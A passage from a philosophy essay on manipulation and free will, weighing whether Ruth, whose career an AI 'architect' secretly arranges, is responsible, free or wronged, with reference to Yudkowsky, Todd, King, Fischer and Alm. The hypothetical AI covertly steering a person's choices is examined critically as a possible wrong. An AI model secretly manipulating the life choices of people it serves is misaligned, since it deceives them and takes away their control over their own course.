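The second premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree. If an AI made up half of any shortfall below a million dollars, each extra dollar a person earned below that amount would leave them only 50 cents better off. Insurance also weakens the link between choices and results, and few people feel that it takes over their lives. The premise is strongest when the helper makes up the whole shortfall, as Ruth's architect does.

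One of the voices in Yudkowsky's dialogue complains that Yudkowsky's view makes a person's welfare depend on the details of how the AI thinks, since a less precise AI could hand over the same $250 and do no harm. Yudkowsky accepts this because people can care about how they reach a result as well as about the result. A commenter suggested that the only thing that matters is what the AI would have done if the person had worked a different amount. That version is easier to apply because it concerns only the AI's conduct, not its thoughts. It also matches the reason for calling Ruth's case steering.

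The fourth premise is the weakest, because Diana satisfies every condition in it. The laws of Ernie's universe are stable and apply to him without exception. She never intervenes after his conception, yet she chose the result. A lawmaker with her foresight could do the same by enacting whichever general rules would lead Ruth to the hospital.

But a lawmaker could steer only a limited number of people this way. Twenty yes-or-no rules, such as whether the buses run at night, allow about a million versions of a city. Suppose that in each version, every resident independently has a 1 percent chance of ending up in the career the lawmaker wants for them. About 10,000 versions would then put Ruth in the intended career, but only about one would do this for three particular people at once. Steering a million residents would take more than six million rules. Yudkowsky requires rules that people can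 understand, and the discussion under his essay includes a proposal that one person should be able to read the entire law in a month. Such a limit would make life predictable and also prevent the lawmaker from having a separate plan for everyone, because there would be too few rules.

Another commenter doubted that good rules could be so simple. A rule against cruelty, for instance, might need an intelligent mind to apply it, and that mind would again be making decisions about people. Impersonal rules also let people come to harm where a kind architect would have intervened. Yudkowsky offers them only as a minimum that any better form of help would have to match.

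### Responsible, free and wronged

When people say that Ruth's life isn't her own, they may mean that she isn't responsible for what she does, that she isn't free, or that someone has wronged her. These judgements can come apart. If compatibilists are right that determinism alone doesn't rule out responsibility, the following answers are plausible:

| Case | Responsible? | Free? | Wronged? |
|---|---|---|---|
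| Chance sends Ruth the three letters | Yes | Yes | No |
| The architect secretly picks them | Yes | Less so | Probably |
| Ruth hires the architect to pick them | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Psychologists replace Sally's values | No | No | Yes |
| A storm changes Natalie's values | No | No | No |

Suppose Ruth falsifies her department's waiting times. She knows it is wrong and could have refused, so her patients can fairly blame her, whoever picked her letters. But if the architect planned the falsification, it would be outrageous for the architect to blame her. Patrick Todd, in *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012), argues that compatibilists can't explain this, and that the best explanation is that manipulated people aren't blameworthy at all. De Marco and Cyr report Matt King's reply that if Ruth were blameless, the architect's blame would be no more out of place than anyone else's, when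 it plainly is more out of place. The architect's complicity explains the difference better, and it leaves Ruth responsible.

Freedom is harder to establish than responsibility. In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana isn't nervous about how Ernie will use his free will, if she gave him any. Todd thinks her calm is better evidence that Ernie can't do otherwise than that he isn't responsible. But a friend who knows that Ruth hates welding isn't nervous that she'll sign up for it either, though she is free to. Confidence alone is therefore weak evidence that someone can't do otherwise. It threatens Ruth's freedom when the confident person has also arranged things so that her preferences make no difference to where she ends up. Fischer has suggested that examples of manipulation trouble people because the victims lose autonomy, which he thinks responsibility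 doesn't require. That fits Ruth well, since she is responsible for each of her choices but has little influence over the course they add up to.

Whether she has been wronged depends on what the architect owed her. De Marco and Cyr mention David Alm's view that manipulated people have a reason for resentment that other people in a deterministic world lack. Alm also thinks this reason is enough to remove their responsibility. That seems too strong, since a man whose friend goads him into a fight can resent the friend and still be to blame for throwing a punch.

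Ernie's complaint is weaker than Ruth's, even though Diana's control over him is more complete. Without her plan he would probably never have existed, so he can't say that she deprived him of a different life. Ruth was already twenty-five when the architect began, and she would have chosen teaching if she had known about the posts.
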